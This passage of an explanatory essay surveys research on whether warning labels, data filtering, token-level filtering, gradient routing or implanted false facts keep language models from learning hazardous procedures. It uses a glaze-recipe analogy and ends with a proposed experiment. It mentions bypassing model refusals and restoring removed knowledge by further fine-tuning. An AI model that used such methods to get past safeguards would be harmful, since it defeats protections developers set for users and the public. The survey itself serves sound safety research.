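A beginner with an accurate recipe and the right powders can still ruin a kiln load, because some of the skill comes only from practice. Weapons-relevant work also takes equipment, materials and experience that a model can't supply by reproducing a text, so the argument covers only part of the danger.

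Labels also have a better chance of working on procedures than on simple facts, because every step of a procedure has to be right. If a model recalls each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole recipe right about 35% of the time. If a label lowered recall of each step to 80%, the model would get the whole recipe right only about 11% of the time. A label could therefore help even if it didn't block most of the learning, although an experienced potter might spot and fix a single wrong step.

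However, a model doesn't always have to be trained on the page itself. Li and colleagues' models worked out some dangerous answers by reversing acceptable sentences. Similarly, a model trained on many texts about glazes might work out a plausible recipe from general knowledge of the powders.

### A warning can support the procedure it accompanies

The handbook's note warning diners about the glaze is some evidence that the recipe works, because nobody would warn diners about a glaze that runs off the pot in the kiln. A reader who doubted the recipe might trust it more after seeing the warning.

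A detailed warning can also add to the recipe. Suppose the author writes that potters must not shorten the cooling time, because this makes the surface release more metal. That sentence helps a careful potter avoid the harm, but it also identifies the step that controls it. Explaining why something is dangerous can overlap with explaining how to do it, so it is hard to write an informative warning that reveals nothing about the method.

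A label that combines a warning with a disclaimer, such as "This recipe is dangerous and doesn't work," might reduce a model's belief in the recipe because it denies the content. But the disclaimers Slocum and colleagues tested had little effect on belief in plausible claims, and an ordinary-looking recipe is plausible. Belief also may not matter much here, because if the model can repeat the recipe, a person can use it whether or not the model believes it works.

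In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning when they graded models' answers to harmful requests. They had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal, how correct it was and how specific it was. They instructed it not to let disclaimers or warnings affect the score, except in creative writing, so a correct, specific answer counted as fully harmful even with a warning attached.

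### Whether models learn labelled procedures

The claim that training on labelled text teaches its content has the most evidence, but none of that evidence comes from long procedures. The training loss rewards a model for predicting the content after a warning, and models trained on code marked "DO NOT USE" later wrote insecure code. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) assume the claim without testing it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they compare deleting text with training on it behind a quality tag, and write that the second approach "still trains models to acquire harmful knowledge".

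How often a procedure appears in the training data probably matters more than whether it carries a warning. Synthetic document fine-tuning typically takes thousands of documents to implant a claim, and a model may recall almost nothing when asked about a recipe that appeared on one obscure page, whether or not the page carried a warning. Rarity is not a dependable safeguard, however, because larger models tend to learn more from fewer examples.

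A label might also confine recall to certain contexts, as markers did in several of the experiments described earlier. A model could learn to give the glaze recipe to people who ask about vases but not to people who ask about mugs, which would be what the handbook's author wanted. This offers less protection for a weapons-relevant procedure, because a person can misstate why they are asking.

Labels may be better at teaching a model to refuse. A company that runs its own model can combine refusals with checks on what users ask and what the model answers, so refusals are worth having even if the knowledge remains. But SafeLM's refusals were easy to bypass, and a company that publishes a model's parameters can't control what others do with it. Warning labels mainly serve alignment, which *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues should be a separate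 goal from capability control. The paper describes alignment as dependent on context and preferences, and capability control as setting hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them.

### Wrapping a procedure and rewriting it

The conclusion applies to a label that surrounds a procedure and leaves its steps intact. A developer could instead replace the whole handbook page with this:

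> Some blue glazes contain metals that can get into food, so potters use them only on decorative pieces.

A model can't learn the recipe from that sentence, because the powders, weights and times are gone, but it can still learn something true and useful about glazes. Both this version and one that kept every quantity could reasonably be called "recontextualization", although their effects on recall would be very different. It is therefore important to find out how many of the steps remain in any rewritten dataset.

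SafeLM's refusal dialogues probably left out most procedures too, while the pages with harmfulness tags kept them.

### What happens when developers remove the text

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter differed only in a shorter final stage of training, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

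The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, which tests proxy knowledge for biothreats. Random guessing among the four options scores 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore excluded the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone.

| Training data | All questions | Questions answerable from the options | Remaining questions |
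|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

On the remaining questions, the filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. In a harder version of the test, where the model scored each answer separately without being shown the alternatives, the filtered models were close to chance. The unfiltered model reached only 36.34% on that version, so there was a smaller margin for the filters to remove.

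The filtered models also did much worse on the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. Guessing well apparently depends on some familiarity with the subject, so any score on this benchmark needs careful interpretation.

The drop was probably not due to unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice on such questions from other subjects, both improved by about 2 percentage points, and the gap between them stayed the same. The weakly filtered model had almost as much general knowledge as the unfiltered one, scoring 44.7% on MMLU compared with 45.7%.

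Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared models trained with and without that text. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering removed a third of that margin. No test of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

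These figures come from one setting of the filter, which Chen and colleagues chose from several as a good compromise. The classifier that best identified purpose-written harmful documents did badly on real training data, and adding it as a second stage slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions. Differences in models, filters and questions could explain why O'Brien and colleagues saw a larger effect.

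Part of the remaining score may not come from missed documents. WMDP comes with a collection of texts that supposedly contain the knowledge its questions test, and O'Brien and colleagues drew their keywords from the biology texts. *SHRED* (2026) found at least one long word from the correct answer in the corresponding texts for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, but many of these matches were coincidental. A substantial share of the questions evidently depends on knowledge from elsewhere. A model that has never seen the hazardous texts could answer some of these questions from general biology.

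Removing text from training also doesn't stop a model from using the same information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. The models lacked the facts but could still read and use them, so a filtered model with a search tool may be less limited than one would expect from its test scores.

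### Filtering individual words

Hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting the whole document also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. One version of the method let the model read those tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The other also replaced each token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

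The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained without the medical documents did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, while their results in other sciences barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology.

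Rathi and Radford also tested the objection that a model can't learn to refuse requests about a dangerous subject if material on that subject was removed from its training data. They trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

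The researchers think the model with placeholders had an easy task, because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at separating one branch of medicine from another, so this approach probably wouldn't teach a model to make fine distinctions between permitted and forbidden questions. Still, the result weakens the case for keeping a full procedure in the training data just to teach refusal.

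This seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on safe pages complied with harmful requests more often. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible because precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, and a model can't reproduce it if that part is missing. By their account, a tendency to be rude or to go along with a bad request needs no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. By this reasoning, critical framing would be most useful for shaping behaviour and less useful for weapons-relevant procedures, which are mostly a matter of knowledge.

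### Labels that act on the training procedure

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the classifier's marks worked very well as labels. Unlike a warning, a mark did not depend on the model interpreting it, because the training program left the marked tokens out of the loss.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used labels in another way, by controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. The training program then treated each document according to its label:

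- For a document labelled as unwanted, it adjusted only the reserved part.
- For a document labelled as harmless, it switched the reserved part off, so that the model learned to manage without it.
- For a document with no clear label, it trained the whole network as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero, which deleted much of what the model had learned from the unwanted documents.

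The researchers tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. At the same level of performance on other subjects, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data. One reason is that the method still works when some data is mislabelled. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled. That text still mainly changed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, presumably because the model already stored its Spanish there. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. The models were very small, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text but did not test whether they could answer questions.

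A developer who can identify hazardous text well enough to add a warning can use the same label for either of these methods. Unlike a warning, neither method depends on the model learning how to treat the labelled text.

### The costs and durability of removal

Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues note that one filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The rest were harmless documents that the model lost as training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed some non-technical articles about the social effects of COVID-19, for example.

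*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a government or company could misuse the same technique to filter out historical events or political views, and that a model can't output information missing from its pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This objection concerns how people might use removal, and it assumes that removal works.

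Someone with access to a model's parameters can try to restore the missing knowledge with further training. In the experiments on language models, this took considerably more effort after filtering than after methods that suppress knowledge once pretraining is over. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made it harder still by filtering medical text out of the training data and also repeatedly adjusting the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting such text.

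Removing such material from the training data may not protect every kind of model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering was moderately effective and fairly selective, and strict filtering worked better in larger models, but modest further training on relevant data restored the lost abilities. Removal is therefore better described as making knowledge harder to obtain from a model, not impossible.

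### Replacing hazardous facts with false ones

A developer could also change the content of a dangerous text while keeping its form, whereas a warning label adds a visible mark and leaves the steps unchanged.

Wang and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku false accounts of a few dangerous topics, then bypassed its refusals and asked about them. The model almost always gave the false account, and its general abilities were roughly unchanged. This doesn't show that the model had lost the true account. Wang and colleagues mention earlier research in which models kept information they had supposedly unlearned, and note that a user might compare several answers or give the model a search tool.

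O'Brien and colleagues hoped the same idea would strengthen their filtering. They had a language model produce two altered versions of a collection of biology papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with the sensitive content replaced by a jumble of school-level cell biology. They mixed these texts into the last stage of pretraining.

Training the filtered models on false documents didn't work. The documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on one test, but on others they were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, because learning wrong facts shouldn't help a model answer correctly. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar with biological vocabulary, which helped the models guess among the answer options. The researchers' results on guessable questions fit this explanation.

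The two groups' documents also differed in consistency. Wang and colleagues based all their documents about a topic on one detailed, consistent account, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a model to alter each paper separately, so the errors in different papers were unrelated. The experiments on mathematical errors suggested that models learn a consistent falsehood more readily than random mistakes. But writing a consistent false account of every hazardous procedure would be a very large job, and Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

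Deliberately misleading a model has other drawbacks. Wang and colleagues point out that current models often express discomfort about being taught falsehoods, and that models might come to trust people less if developers did this routinely. They recommend caution outside research and suggest that developers who use the method tell the model so. Telling the model is itself a kind of disclaimer, and it probably wouldn't restore the true account, since a general warning after training did little to correct implanted beliefs.

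### What a direct test would look like

The filtering studies tested models trained without the text, but none tested a model trained on the same text with a warning attached. They support the argument about procedures only indirectly, by showing that the knowledge depends heavily on having the text in the training data. In principle, a model trained on the labelled text could learn as much as one trained on the plain text, as little as one trained without it, or anything in between.

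A researcher could test whether warnings stop a model from learning a procedure by using invented glaze recipes, which no model has seen and which can't hurt anyone. The researcher would designate 1,000 recipes as unsafe, each with its own powders, weights, temperature and cooling time, and train four models, each on a different form of these recipes. All four models would also train on 1,000 safe recipes written in the same style but without warnings, so that a warning would distinguish unsafe recipes from safe ones.

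| Version | Training text for the unsafe glazes | Expected recall if the argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The recipe alone | High |
| Labelled | The same recipe with a warning before and after it | About as high as with plain text |
| Rewritten | An explanation of the danger, without quantities or steps | About as low as with deleted text |
| Deleted | Unrelated text of the same length | Close to guessing |

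To measure recall, the researcher would ask for each recipe in several wordings and check each quantity and whether the whole recipe was right. Some requests should mention vases, some should mention mugs, and some should repeat the warning. If the labelled model gave the recipe only when the request included the warning, it would have learned the recipe conditionally. With 1,000 recipes, the chance error in the difference between two models would be at most about 4 percentage points, but the researcher would also need to repeat the training to see how much the results vary between runs.

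The researcher has to take these measurements before training the models to refuse, because refusals would hide what the models have stored. The researcher would then train a copy of each model to refuse requests for some of the unsafe glazes, and test it on requests for the other unsafe glazes and for the safe ones. The labelled and rewritten models might do best on this test, because they have learned which glazes are dangerous. If the rewritten model refused as reliably as the labelled one but couldn't recall the recipes, a developer would have little reason to keep the steps in the training data.

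The experiment should also vary the number of pages that contain each recipe, perhaps from one to 1,000. Labels may matter most for recipes that a model has barely learned, and few experiments on labels have looked at text that rare. A more realistic version could use Rathi and Radford's set-up, replace the invented recipes with real medical text, and train one additional model on that text with warnings around it. This version would be harder to score, because a model can learn medical facts from many sources, but it would show whether the result holds for the kind of text that developers have to deal with.
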